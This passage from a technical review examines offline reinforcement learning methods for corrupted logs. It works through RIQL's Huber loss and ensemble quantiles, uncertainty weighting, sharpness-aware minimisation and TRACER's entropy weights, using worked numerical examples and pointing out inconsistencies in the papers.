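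Coverage is also hard to check, because it partly depends on the clean log and the user has only the corrupted one. Knowing $c$ helps here too, because replacing a share $c$ of the records can change any pair's share of the log by at most $c$. If $c$ is 5% and a pair makes up 12% of the corrupted log, it made up at least 7% of the clean one. A pair that makes up 4% of the corrupted log may not have appeared in the clean one.

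## Robust losses and uncertainty weights

A learner that can't identify corrupted records can still limit each record's effect on the policy. Robust IQL (RIQL), from Yang, Zhong and colleagues, does this with a different loss and a cautious estimate from several Q networks. Ye and colleagues instead give some records less weight when fitting $Q$. Neither method models the clean distribution, and both assume that the records the networks disagree on are the corrupted ones.

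### How RIQL changes IQL

RIQL first normalises the states, rescaling each coordinate to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across all states and next states in the log. Earlier research found little benefit from this step on clean data, but Yang, Zhong and colleagues found that it improved IQL in most corrupted settings. They suggest that it stops coordinates with large values from having too much influence.

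Normalisation uses the mean and standard deviation of the corrupted log. The benchmark's random noise hardly changes them. If it alters 30% of the states, the pooled standard deviation rises by about 2%. But if a faulty sensor replaced one value in 1,000 with a number 1,000 standard deviations away, the standard deviation would grow about 32-fold, and normalising would squeeze the correct values into a narrow range.

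RIQL then trains $K$ Q networks, each with the loss

$$L_Q(\theta_i)=\mathbb E_{(s,a,r,s')\sim B}\Big[\ell_\delta\big(r+\gamma V_\psi(s')-Q_{\theta_i}(s,a)\big)\Big],$$

where $\ell_\delta$ is the Huber loss. It sorts the $K$ estimates for each record and takes a low quantile, $Q_\alpha$. This quantile replaces the smaller of two estimates in IQL's losses for $V$ and the policy, so a record's imitation weight becomes $e^{\beta(Q_\alpha-V_\psi)}$.

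The extra networks cost little. On the hopping robot, 1,000 updates took 9.2 seconds with RIQL and 8.7 with IQL.

### The Huber loss

The Huber loss is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones:

$$\ell_\delta(x)=\begin{cases}x^2/(2\delta)&\text{if }|x|\le\delta,\\|x|-\delta/2&\text{if }|x|>\delta.\end{cases}$$

Under squared error, a target 100 away from the current estimate affects that estimate 100 times as much as a target 1 away. The Huber loss with $\delta=1$ gives both targets equal effect. This limits the damage from the heavy-tailed targets that corrupted next states produce.

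In the earlier example of false dead ends, a fault replaced 1% of next states and the estimated value fell from 100 to about 50. With the Huber loss at $\delta=1$, the false targets lower the estimate by only about 0.01 per step. This adds up to about 1 over all later steps, so the estimate is about 99.

A small $\delta$ makes the loss resemble absolute error, which is minimised by the median, and a large $\delta$ makes it resemble squared error, which is minimised by the mean. The appendix of the RIQL paper describes the opposite effect. It reports that $\delta=0.1$ usually worked best for corrupted states and actions and gave results closest to IQL's, which would make sense if the reported values were inversely related to the $\delta$ in the formula. Anyone reusing these settings should check which version the code implements.

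Trimmed means also limit the influence of extreme values. *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards* (2024) gives an example in which a good action earns 1 and a bad one earns −1. An attacker who alters 1% of the rewards can reverse the order of the two means by recording −100 for the good action and 100 for the bad one. The paper's estimator uses half of the rewards to set a low and a high cut-off, moves any reward in the other half that lies outside them to the nearer cut-off, and averages that half. The estimator needs to know the corruption rate, and its formula for the cut-offs works only for rates below 1/16, whereas the benchmark's rate is 30%. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) adapts the estimator to a random number of false samples.

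### Lemma 5 and the zero-mean condition

Yang, Zhong and colleagues justify the Huber loss with their Lemma 5. It assumes that each recorded target is the expected target under the clean rewards and transitions, plus a noise term $e$. The noise must average zero, and $\mathbb E|e|^{1+\nu}$ must be finite for some $\nu>0$, which allows an infinite variance. Up to constant factors, the largest error in the fitted $Q$ is then at most

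$$N^{-\min\{\nu/(1+\nu),\,1/2\}}.$$

Reducing this bound tenfold takes 100 times as many records at $\nu=1$ and 1,000 times as many at $\nu=0.5$.

The proof treats $Q$ as a table with a separate entry for each state-action pair, so it doesn't cover a neural network that generalises between continuous states. The paper also states the zero-mean condition for given $s$, $a$ and $s'$, which would rule out even ordinary randomness in the next state, but the proof needs it only for given $s$ and $a$.

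Most of the corruption discussed so far violates the condition. The table reuses the version of the two-state example in which each run ends after one decision and the usual action in each state earns 1. All values are for actions in $s_1$, and the last column uses $\delta=0.1$.

| Corruption | Action | True mean | Recorded mean | Huber estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of rewards replaced with numbers from −30 to 30 | Left | 1 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
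| Signs of 30% of rewards flipped | Left | 1 | 0.40 | 0.96 |
| Signs of two thirds of this action's rewards flipped | Left | 1 | −0.33 | −0.95 |
| 30% of action labels random | Right | 0 | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| 30% of state labels swapped | Right | 0 | 0.79 | 0.97 |

The recorded mean is wrong in every row, so Lemma 5 covers none of these cases. The Huber loss still helps when most of an action's recorded rewards are correct, but it gives a worse estimate than the ordinary mean when most are false. Rare actions can easily end up with mostly false rewards when the corruption affects labels.

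Noise in the next states can violate the condition even if it averages to zero. For a balanced robot, a shift in either direction tends to lower the value, so the errors in $V(s')$ don't cancel. The adversarial attack on next states is designed to find states with low values.

A fixed $\delta$ can also give the wrong value when the log is uncorrupted. Suppose the robot really reaches a dead end 1% of the time. The log would look the same as the one with false dead ends, but the true value would be about 50. The noise averages zero and has a finite variance, yet the Huber loss at $\delta=1$ gives 99, however long the log is. The theorem behind Lemma 5 requires a "proper" $\delta$, which must grow with the length of the log when the noise is lopsided like this, but RIQL's experiments use fixed values.

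### What the quantile does to a disputed record

Suppose a log contains two actions equally often in some state. Five networks estimate the value of one action at 9.8, 9.9, 10.0, 10.1 and 10.2, and the value of the other at 9.0, 9.5, 10.0, 10.5 and 11.0. Both sets average 10, but the networks disagree more about the second action.

RIQL takes the estimate at position $\alpha(K-1)+1$ in the sorted list, interpolating where necessary. With five networks, $\alpha=0.25$ gives the second-lowest estimate. The table uses RIQL's standard settings of $\tau=0.7$ and $\beta=3$.

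| $\alpha$ | $Q_\alpha$, agreed action | $Q_\alpha$, disputed action | $V(s)$ | Weight, agreed action | Weight, disputed action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 9.90 | 9.50 | 9.78 | 1.43 | 0.43 |
| 0.1 | 9.84 | 9.20 | 9.65 | 1.78 | 0.26 |

The disagreement lowers the state's value, and the Bellman equation propagates this reduction to earlier states. The disagreement also makes the policy copy the disputed action less. At $\alpha=0.1$, that action gets about a seventh of the other action's weight.

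IQL's minimum is the special case $K=2$ and $\alpha=0$. With independent normal errors, the second-lowest of five estimates is $0.50\sigma$ too low on average, close to the $0.56\sigma$ for the minimum of two. But a single network with an extremely low estimate has little effect on the second-lowest of five, whereas it determines the minimum of two. For the hopping robot with corrupted next states, where IQL's values had collapsed, Yang, Zhong and colleagues chose $\alpha=0.5$, the median, which has no penalty on average.

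Ordinary pessimistic methods also penalise disagreement between networks, but mainly for actions outside the logged data, where Levine and colleagues expect uncertainty to be greater. *Pessimistic Bootstrapping for Uncertainty-Driven Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses this disagreement to measure how far a state-action pair lies from the logged data. RIQL never evaluates $Q$ at unseen actions, so its penalty applies only to logged records.

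### Measured penalties and the ablation

Yang, Zhong and colleagues measured the penalty (the networks' mean estimate minus $Q_\alpha$) on the clean and attacked parts of a dataset. The penalty was larger on the attacked part, and it increased with a larger $K$ or a smaller $\alpha$. This supports the method on average, but a comparison between groups doesn't show how many clean records also receive large penalties.

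Removing any one of RIQL's components reduced performance on logs of a walking and a hopping robot in which 20% of each element (state, action, reward and next state) was corrupted. Removing the Huber loss did the most harm. When each element was corrupted separately, normalisation helped in all four cases. The Huber loss helped more with corrupted rewards and next states, and the quantile helped more with corrupted states and actions.

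That last result is surprising, because RIQL uses the quantile to fix the instability that corrupted next states cause. The Huber loss may already prevent most of that instability. The version without the quantile used the minimum of two networks instead, so the ablation compares two kinds of penalty and doesn't show how RIQL would do without a penalty.

The search for settings covered two values of $K$, three of $\alpha$ and four of $\delta$, and the chosen values differ by robot and by corrupted element. Someone with a real log may not know which element is corrupt, and can't test candidate settings in a clean environment.

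### Uncertainty weighting

Ye and colleagues fit $Q$ by weighted regression, dividing each record's squared error by $\sigma_i^2$. With $z_i$ for the record's state and action,

$$\sigma_i^2=\max\left(1,\;\frac1\omega\,\sup_{f,f'}\frac{|f(z_i)-f'(z_i)|}{\sqrt{\lambda+\sum_j\big(f(z_j)-f'(z_j)\big)^2/\sigma_j^2}}\right).$$

The constant $\omega$ (their $\alpha$) sets how much uncertainty a record may have before it loses weight, and $\lambda$ is a small positive constant. The fraction is large if two candidate value functions can differ greatly at $z_i$ while almost agreeing on the rest of the log. Each weight depends on all the others, so the algorithm starts with every $\sigma_i=1$ and recomputes the $\sigma_i$ until no $\sigma_i^2$ more than doubles in a round.

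The formula doesn't include rewards or next states, so a true and a false record with the same state and action get the same weight. That weight depends on how well the data cover the state and action, not on whether the record is true. If $Q$ were a table, each entry would be an average over its records, and weighting those records equally would leave the average unchanged. The weights matter when records share parameters, as in a linear model or a neural network. A false target at an unusual state and action can then distort the estimates for many other records, and the weight limits this effect.

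The practical version is Uncertainty Weighted MSG (UWMSG), based on a pessimistic algorithm called MSG. It trains ten Q networks and estimates $\sigma$ from the standard deviation of their outputs:

$$\sigma(s,a)=\mathrm{clip}\big(\mu\cdot\mathrm{std}_i[Q_{\theta_i}(s,a)],\,1,\,\sigma_{\max}\big).$$

The $\mathrm{clip}$ function keeps the result between 1 and $\sigma_{\max}$. With $\mu=0.5$ and $\sigma_{\max}$ at least 2, a record on which the standard deviation is 4 gets a quarter of the normal weight. The paper's main text gives a different formula, $\sigma^2=\max(\mathrm{std},1)$, which has no $\mu$ and reduces the weight more slowly as disagreement grows. Both versions treat $\sigma$ as a fixed number during training, so the networks can't reduce their loss by disagreeing more.

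UWMSG roughly doubled MSG's average return when Ye and colleagues corrupted rewards or next states. Their theory covers only these two kinds of corruption. In their model, the state and action are correct and only the target is wrong, so giving the record less weight limits the error. When the state or action is wrong, the regression fits a possibly correct target at the wrong input, and the weight depends on how well the data cover that input. If the wrong input is common in the data, the record keeps its full weight.

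Random noise in actions is a partial exception. Yang, Zhong and colleagues found that the weights raised MSG's score from 25.3 to 61.2 on the walking robot and from 37.6 to 82.0 on the hopping robot, perhaps because noisy actions look unusual and so get less weight. With random noise in the states, UWMSG scored at most 11.3 on any of the three robots.

### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Another approach changes only the optimiser. Xu and Chen (2025), in *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, suggest that corrupted data creates sharp minima in the value function's loss, where small changes cause large errors. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for flatter ones. At each update, it moves the parameters $\theta$ a distance $\rho$ in the direction that increases the loss fastest:

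$$\theta'=\theta+\rho\,\frac{\nabla L(\theta)}{\|\nabla L(\theta)\|}.$$

SAM then computes the gradient at $\theta'$ and uses it to update the original $\theta$, so each update needs two gradient computations. Suppose that the loss is $100x^2$ at distance $x$ from one minimum and $0.1+x^2$ at distance $x$ from another. The first minimum is better under the ordinary objective, because its loss is 0. But the highest loss within distance $\rho=0.1$ is 1 for the first minimum and 0.11 for the second, so SAM favours the second.

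Xu and Chen apply SAM only to the $V$ network, because applying it to the policy or the Q networks alone reduced RIQL's score in a preliminary test. In their main experiments, they corrupt either the states or a mixture of states, actions and rewards, and use three random seeds per setting. The table shows average scores.

| Corruption | IQL | IQL with SAM | RIQL | RIQL with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
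| Random | 34.47 | 44.40 | 33.97 | 39.47 |
| Adversarial | 22.45 | 36.03 | 38.20 | 40.09 |

The paper claims consistent improvement in all settings, but RIQL's score fell in 4 of its 12 settings. Almost half of IQL's gain in the adversarial settings comes from one setting, where the score rose from 16 to 55 with a standard deviation of 28 across seeds.

The evidence for the explanation is also limited. Xu and Chen show a smoother reward surface for only one robot. When they varied the amount of corruption, SAM helped IQL at every level, but the gain didn't grow steadily with the corruption, and they didn't test it on a clean log. SAM may therefore improve value learning in general, whether or not the data is corrupted. A flatter minimum also doesn't remove a bias that most of the records share.

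### When corrupted records look certain

Xu and Chen point out that corruption may not always show up as uncertainty. The assumption that it does suits the benchmark's random noise, which often creates unusual states and actions, but it works less well when false records agree with one another.

In a log of 10,000 records from the two-state example with random action labels, about 1,100 records carry the label "right" in $s_1$. Their mean recorded reward is 0.61, with a standard error of about 0.015. If five networks each learn from a different resample of the log, their estimates will differ by about 0.015. RIQL's penalty at $\alpha=0.25$ is then about 0.007, while the estimate is 0.61 too high. More data would shrink the penalty but leave the bias unchanged.

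An attacker can remove even this small disagreement by giving every record of an action the same false reward. Networks trained on the same records may also agree more than they should. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that simple ensembles of Q networks have little diversity in practice and underestimate uncertainty.

Rare clean records cause the opposite error. *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes ensembles as giving similar values where data are plentiful and diverse values where they are scarce. Suppose returns have a standard deviation of 10 and a log has only ten records of a good action, all clean. The standard error of the action's mean return is about 3.2, so RIQL's penalty at $\alpha=0.25$ is about 1.6. With $\beta=3$ and $V$ held fixed, this penalty cuts the action's imitation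 weight by a factor of more than 100.

The settings chosen for RIQL in mazes, where successful runs are rare, are consistent with this problem. In 8 of the 16 combinations of maze and corrupted element, Yang, Zhong and colleagues used $\alpha=0.5$ with three networks, which removes the average penalty.

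## TRACER's learned models of actions, rewards and states

TRACER keeps RIQL's Huber loss and its low quantile over several networks, and adds three networks that each predict one element of a record from the others. If a recorded steering command doesn't fit the reward and the vehicle's next position, a network that has learned how these elements usually go together could in principle supply a better command. But the networks learn from the corrupted log, so they fit the corrupted distributions best, and TRACER's policy still copies the recorded actions.

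### The graphical model

Yang, Wang and colleagues start from a diagram of a run that connects each action value to the states, actions and rewards around it. The log contains the states, actions and rewards, but the algorithm has to infer the action values. An error in any logged state, action or reward makes the action value harder to infer, so the researchers treat every kind of corruption as uncertainty about that value.

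TRACER represents this uncertainty with a network called the critic, $D_\theta(s,a,r)$. It gives the distribution of the return after a record's state, action and reward. Three smaller networks, the learned conditional models, work in the other direction:

- $p_{\varphi_a}(a|D,s,r,s')$ predicts the action.
- $p_{\varphi_r}(r|D,s,a)$ predicts the reward.
- $p_{\varphi_s}(s|D,a,r)$ predicts the state.

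TRACER has no network that predicts the next state. Modelling it in the same way would require a critic that takes two more states, another action and another reward as inputs. TRACER uses the next state only in the Bellman target and as an input to the action model.

### The variational loss

Variational inference replaces a probability distribution that is hard to compute with a simpler one, $q$. It chooses $q$ by maximising a lower bound on the log probability of something known. In TRACER's loss for actions, the known quantity is a return $D$ and the unknown one is the action. Write $q(a)$ for $p_{\varphi_a}(a|D,s,r,s')$. For any $q$,

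$$\log p(D|s,r)=\mathbb E_{a\sim q}\left[\log\frac{p(D,a|s,r)}{q(a)}\right]+\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(\cdot|D,s,r)\big).$$

The KL divergence is never negative, so the first term is a lower bound. Yang, Wang and colleagues then write $p(D,a|s,r)$ as $\pi_B(a|s)\,p_\theta(D|s,a,r)$, which assumes that the reward gives no information about the action beyond what the state gives. Substituting this and changing the sign turns the bound into a loss:

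$$L_{D|A}=\mathbb E\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,\pi_B(\cdot|s)\big)-\mathbb E_{a\sim q}\log p_\theta(D|s,a,r)\Big].$$

The first part keeps the action model close to the recorded actions. The second favours actions that make the return $D$ likely. The same steps give the losses for rewards and states:

$$L_{D|R}=\mathbb E\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\varphi_r}\,\|\,\rho_B(\cdot|s,a)\big)-\mathbb E_{r\sim p_{\varphi_r}}\log p_\theta(D|s,a,r)\Big],$$

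$$L_{D|S}=\mathbb E\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\varphi_s}\,\|\,p_B\big)-\mathbb E_{s\sim p_{\varphi_s}}\log p_\theta(D|s,a,r)\Big].$$

The paper describes the recorded elements as observations from which TRACER infers $D$, but its derivation infers the action from $D$. Under the paper's assumption about the reward, the bound is exact when $q(a)$ is proportional to $\pi_B(a|s)\,p_\theta(D|s,a,r)$, which is Bayes' rule with $\pi_B$ as the prior. If going right often gives a return of 3 and going left almost never does, then $D=3$ is evidence of going right. But averaging these posteriors over all the returns that the model generates in a state gives $\pi_B$ again, and the clean policy does not appear in the loss.

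### From the bound to a Gaussian fit

The KL term requires a formula for $\pi_B$, but the log supplies only samples. Yang, Wang and colleagues therefore exchange the two distributions, citing generalised variational inference, a framework that allows other measures of difference. For actions, the exchanged term is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_B\,\|\,q)=\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi_B}\big[\log\pi_B(a|s)-\log q(a)\big].$$

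The first logarithm doesn't depend on $q$, so minimising this expression means giving the recorded actions as high a probability as possible. If $q$ is a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, each record contributes, up to a constant,

$$\tfrac12\Big[(\mu-a)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\mu-a)+\log|\Sigma|\Big].$$

The action model is fitted by ordinary regression on the recorded actions, with an estimate of the prediction error. The reward and state models have the same kind of loss, and $L_{\rm first}$ is the sum of the three losses. In practice, TRACER replaces the squared errors with Huber losses.

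The exchange matters when a Gaussian can't match the data. The original KL term penalises the model for predicting actions absent from the log, so the model would tend to settle on one common action. The exchanged term penalises it for missing any recorded action, so it spreads out. In the two-state example with random action labels, the log shows left 78% of the time in $s_1$. If left is −1 and right is +1, the Gaussian fitted without the model's other inputs has a mean of −0.56, which is an action nobody took, and a standard deviation of 0.83.

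### Replacing recorded elements with predictions

For the second part of each loss, TRACER draws a sample $\hat a$, $\hat r$ or $\hat s$ from the matching model and puts it in place of the recorded element. The critic's output should then stay the same:

$$L_{\rm second}=\mathbb E\sum_j\Big[\ell_\delta\big(D^{u_j}(s,a,r)-D_\theta^{u_j}(s,\hat a,r)\big)+\ell_\delta\big(D^{u_j}(s,a,r)-D_\theta^{u_j}(s,a,\hat r)\big)+\ell_\delta\big(D^{u_j}(s,a,r)-D_\theta^{u_j}(\hat s,a,r)\big)\Big].$$

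Here $D^u$ is the $u$-quantile of the return, the value that the return falls below with probability $u$. In each comparison, only the second distribution has trainable parameters in the formula, so the first is the target.

If a record is clean and $\hat a$ differs from the recorded action, this loss pushes the critic to value the two actions equally, which can hide a real difference that weighted imitation depends on. States are the hardest to predict. In the simulated robots, a state has more coordinates than the action, reward and return together, so many states fit the same inputs and $\hat s$ may be far from $s$.

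A coefficient $\eta$ balances $L_{\rm first}$ against $L_{\rm second}$. The paper describes $\eta$ as decaying linearly from 0.0001 to 0.01, although this is an increase, and doesn't state which term $\eta$ multiplies.

### Learning the action-value distribution

TRACER also trains the critic on Bellman targets, as IQL and RIQL do. An even gamble on 0 or 10 has a quantile of 0 at $u=0.25$ and of 10 at $u=0.75$, so a set of quantiles describes the whole distribution. Each of the $K$ critics has the loss

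$$L_D(\theta_i)=\mathbb E_B\left[\frac1{J'}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\sum_{m=1}^{J'}\big|u_j-\mathbf 1(e_{jm}<0)\big|\,\ell_\delta(e_{jm})\right],\qquad e_{jm}=r+\gamma Z^{u'_m}(s')-D_{\theta_i}^{u_j}(s,a,r),$$

where $Z$ is the distribution of the state value and the fractions $u_j$ and $u'_m$ are random numbers between 0 and 1. (The paper writes $\tau$ for $u$.) At $u=0.8$, a target well above the estimate pulls it four times as hard as a target well below. The estimate therefore settles roughly where 80% of the targets lie below it.

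The main experiments use five critics and 32 fractions, which makes TRACER about twice as slow as RIQL. On the hopping robot, 1,000 updates take 19.4 seconds with TRACER and 9.2 seconds with RIQL.

A further network learns $Z$ with IQL's expectile loss, applied to one fraction at a time:

$$L_Z(\psi)=\mathbb E_B\sum_j L_2^\tau\big(D_\alpha^{u_j}(s,a,r)-Z_\psi^{u_j}(s)\big).$$

Here $\tau$ is again IQL's expectile setting, and $D_\alpha$ is RIQL's quantile across the $K$ networks.

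Because $D(s,a,r)$ takes the reward as an input, it depends on the reward in the particular record, whereas IQL's $Q(s,a)$ averages over random rewards. Suppose an action earns 0 or 2 with equal probability, whatever happens next. A record with the higher reward then has an advantage that is 2 higher, so at $\beta=3$ the policy copies the same action about 400 times as strongly from that record as from one with the lower reward, before any cap on the weights. A false high reward would raise its record's weight in the same way. The paper's appendix describes a critic without the reward input, which would avoid the problem, but the comparison with $\hat r$ requires that input.

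The paper also defines $Q$ as the sum of the sampled quantiles. The intended definition is presumably their average, since a sum over 32 quantiles would multiply every advantage by 32.

### The entropy weight

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. A distribution spread evenly over an interval of width $w$ has entropy $\log w$, so the exponential of its entropy is $w$. TRACER multiplies each record's $L_{\rm first}+L_{\rm second}$ by $1/\exp(\mathcal H)$, where $\mathcal H$ is the entropy of the critic's output for that record, so records with widely spread returns count less. As the paper defines it, the weight doesn't apply to $L_D$, $L_Z$ or the policy loss, and a suspicious record keeps its full influence on those terms.

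To estimate the entropy, TRACER sorts the quantiles and computes

$$\mathcal H=-\sum_{j=2}^{J}\hat p_j\,\big(D^{u_j}-D^{u_{j-1}}\big)\log\hat p_j,$$

where $\hat p_j$ is the average of two neighbouring gaps between fractions. The formula treats $\hat p_j$ as a probability density. But a gap between two fractions is the probability that the return falls between the two quantiles, and the density is that probability divided by the distance between them. If the fractions are evenly spaced, every $\hat p_j$ is about $1/J$ and the formula reduces to

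$$\mathcal H\approx\frac{\log J}{J}\,\big(D^{u_J}-D^{u_1}\big).$$

With 32 fractions, this is about 0.11 times the distance between the lowest and highest quantiles. It still grows with the spread, but it changes the weights: doubling the spread should halve $1/\exp(\mathcal H)$, but under the printed formula it squares $1/\exp(\mathcal H)$. The conference version has the same formula, and the preprint by Yang, Wang and colleagues has only one listed version, from 1 November 2024.

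TRACER then divides the entropy by the average sampled return in the training batch. With the printed formula, this makes the weights independent of the reward scale, but it can also bring them close to 1. If returns average 100 and one record's quantiles span 50, its weight is about 0.95. A negative average would reverse the weighting, so that records with a wider spread get more weight.

The TRACER paper doesn't state whether the weights stay fixed during an update, as they do in Ye and colleagues' method. If the weights aren't fixed, the critic can reduce its loss by making its distributions wider.

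### One mislabelled record, step by step

In state $s_1$ of the two-state example, a fault has replaced 30% of the action labels with coin flips. In one record, the agent went left and received a reward of 1, but the action is labelled "right". Suppose that every reward in this state is 1, that going left gives returns of roughly 9 to 12, and that going right gives a return of about 3.

Of the records labelled right in $s_1$, 61% are really left, so the critic's distribution for right mixes both actions. Its quantiles might be:

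| Recorded action | $u=0.2$ | $u=0.4$ | $u=0.6$ | $u=0.8$ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 10.5 |
| Right | 3 | 8 | 10 | 11 | 8.0 |

**Bellman targets.** If the next state's value has quantiles of 8, 9, 10 and 11, the targets at $\gamma=0.99$ are about 8.9, 9.9, 10.9 and 11.9. These targets raise all four quantiles for the action "right", which already average far above the true value of 3.

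**Fitting the action model.** Suppose the next state reveals which way the agent went. When the agent went left, 85% of the records carry the label left (−1) and 15% the label right (+1). The best Gaussian fit has a mean of −0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.71. Each false label contributes 2.5 to the fitting loss, compared with −0.25 for each correct label, and pulls the mean towards +1.

**Replacing the action.** Suppose the model draws $\hat a=-0.9$, which is nearly correct. TRACER compares the record's quantiles (3, 8, 10 and 11) with the critic's quantiles at −0.9, which are close to those for left. The two sets differ by about 6, 2, 1 and 1. Since the record's quantiles are the target, the loss lowers the values for left. The nearly correct prediction therefore spreads the bad estimate for right to left, the good action. The record's Bellman targets would be a better target, because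 they describe going left.

The entropy formula as printed in the paper gives 2.58 for right and 0.97 for left. If returns in the batch average 10, this record, labelled right, gets a weight of 0.77 and a record labelled left gets 0.91, so this record counts 85% as much. With a standard entropy estimate from the same quantiles and no division by the batch average, it would count about 46% as much.

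**Copying the action.** At $\tau=0.7$ the state's value is about 10.23. At $\beta=3$ the record's imitation weight is about 0.001, so the policy hardly copies the false action. The policy avoids the error because going right still has a lower estimated value than going left. If TRACER had relabelled the record with $\hat a$, the record would have been a useful example of going left, with a weight of about 2.2.

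### What the conditional models converge to

The paper states that the first terms of the three losses are meant to estimate $\pi_B$, $\rho_B$ and $p_B$. With enough data, a Gaussian fit learns the mean and variance of the recorded element among records with the same inputs, so it learns the errors too. In the worked example, 15% of the agent's left turns are mislabelled, and the action model reproduces that error rate.

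Including $D$ as an input can make this worse. The critic computes $D$ from the recorded action, so $D$ contains information about that action even when the recorded action is false. In the example, a sampled return of 3 almost certainly comes from a record labelled "right", so an action model that uses $D$ predicts the false labels more accurately.

Three parts of TRACER could move the models away from the corrupted distributions. One is the Huber loss, which moves a prediction towards the value in most records. The next table gives the average action under the clean policy, the average in the log, and the Huber estimate at $\delta=0.1$. The estimate leaves out the model's other inputs and fixes the model's standard deviation at 1. The second row uses the earlier log in which $s_2$ makes up only 10% of the clean data.

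| Corruption | Clean average | Recorded average | Huber estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of action labels random, in $s_1$ | −0.80 | −0.56 | −0.97 |
| 30% of state labels swapped, in rare $s_2$ | 0.80 | −0.47 | −0.96 |

In the first row, the Huber estimate moves past the clean average and comes close to the most common action. In the second, most of the records labelled $s_2$ come from $s_1$, so the estimate moves further from the clean policy. The Huber loss does best when the other inputs narrow the records to a mostly correct group. If the next state shows that the agent went left, and $D$ gives the model no information, the estimate in the first example is −0.98, almost exactly the true action.

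Entropy weights change how much each record counts in the fit. In the worked example, they reduce the share of right in $s_1$ from 22% to 19%, while the clean share is 10%. The standard entropy estimate would give 12%, and the printed formula without division by the batch average would give 5%. Nothing in the method ensures that the result is 10%. The critic's inputs are the state, action and reward, so a true and a false record with the same values for all three get the same weight. This means 61% of the records labelled right are still mislabelled, however much TRACER reduces their weight.

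A corrupted next state isn't one of those inputs, so it can change a record's weight only by changing what the critic learns from the target.

The third possible influence is the requirement that $D$ stay the same when a prediction replaces a recorded element. A prediction identical to the recorded element always satisfies this requirement, even if that element is corrupted. Any other action to which the critic gives the same distribution of returns also satisfies it. The requirement therefore doesn't particularly favour predicting the clean element.

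In their discussion of limitations, Yang, Wang and colleagues suggest that future methods could use large language models to introduce prior knowledge of clean data. TRACER has no such outside information, so it can infer what the clean log was like only from regularities in the corrupted one.

### The policy still copies the log

TRACER trains its policy with RIQL's weighted imitation loss, which uses states and actions from $B$. The conditional models can affect the policy only by changing the critic, so $\pi_B$ remains a factor in the target policy however accurate the values become.

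Take the version of the two-state example where the usual action earns 1, the other earns 0 and the run then ends, and suppose TRACER removed every error from the values. At $\beta=3$, a policy trained on clean data takes the wrong action 0.6% of the time. Training on random action labels raises this rate to 1.4% in $s_1$. Training on the log where $s_2$ is rare and the fault swaps state labels raises it to 12% in $s_2$, because the wrong action looks like the usual one in that log.

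Theorem A.4, TRACER's theoretical guarantee, doesn't involve the conditional models or the entropy weights, so it would be the same without them.

A method could instead use the predictions to repair the log. Xu and colleagues' Robust Decision Transformer, which learns from sequences of records, does something similar by repeatedly correcting the data during training.

### The entropy test

TRACER's entropy weights rely on the critic's distributions being wider for corrupted records. To test whether they are, Yang, Wang and colleagues labelled each record as clean or corrupted but didn't use the labels in training. Every 50 epochs, they drew 500 batches, each with 32 clean and 32 corrupted records, and counted the batches in which the corrupted records had the higher average entropy. The count fluctuated but rose during training. Corrupted records also tended to have higher entropy in a version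 of TRACER without the weights, so the weighting doesn't create the difference by itself.

The paper calls this count "accuracy", but it isn't the share of records that the entropy classifies correctly. Averaging over 32 records removes most of the variation between individual records, so even a small difference between the groups shows up in most batches. The next table compares the batch result with the best possible classification of single records by entropy, assuming that entropies are normally distributed with the same standard deviation in both groups.

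| Difference between the groups, in standard deviations | Records classified correctly | Batches with higher average entropy for corrupted records |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 66% |
| 0.25 | 55% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 98% |

TRACER has to weight each record separately, so the middle column is the relevant one.

A few extreme records could also produce a good test result. Suppose 5% of the corrupted records have very high entropy and the rest look exactly like clean ones. About 81% of batches then contain at least one extreme record, and about half of the other batches are correct by chance. The test result would be about 90%, although entropy can't distinguish 95% of the corrupted records from clean ones.

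The test used logs with all four elements corrupted, in which random false rewards can be as large as 30. These may account for much of the difference, since the critic takes the reward as an input. Separate results for each element would show whether the entropy also detects smaller errors in states and actions. A histogram of single-record entropies, or the share of corrupted records among those with the lowest weights, would test the weighting more directly.

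### Removing parts of TRACER

Yang, Wang and colleagues also trained TRACER without the entropy weights. They report that the weights improved performance, and they plot the means and standard deviations for the comparison. The weights may have helped by distinguishing corrupted records from clean ones, but a weight below 1 also shrinks the whole variational loss relative to the Bellman loss, which could explain the gain too. Giving every record the same average weight would separate the two effects.

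Another comparison tested TRACER against a version without the variational part, which is RIQL with value distributions. TRACER did better over four random seeds on a log of a walking robot with random corruption in all four elements. This is the most direct evidence that the additions help, but it comes from one dataset. The comparison also used a Huber threshold of 1.0, whereas the main experiment on the same robot and corruption used 0.1.

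The variational part could help even if the models get no closer to the clean distributions. Training a critic to give similar outputs when its inputs change makes it smoother, which may limit the effect of any single false record. A useful control would replace the models' samples with the recorded element plus noise of the same size. If the control did as well as TRACER, the benefit would come from smoothing, not from the models' predictions.

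### Random environments and consistent errors

High entropy can be correct even for a clean record. In discussing earlier work, Yang, Wang and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about a model's parameters from randomness inherent in the data or environment, and state that TRACER captures the latter. That randomness includes ordinary chance as well as corruption. Suppose a clean record comes from a state where the robot falls half the time, so that the return is 0 or 10. With the same four fractions and batch average as before, its weight is 0.72, lower than the mislabelled record's 0.77. With more data, the odds of falling could be estimated more precisely, but the return would be just as random, so the weight would stay low.

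False records can have low entropy if they are consistent. If an attacker gives every record of an action the same false return, all the quantiles are equal. The printed formula then gives an entropy of 0 and a weight of 1, which is the highest possible when returns are positive on average.

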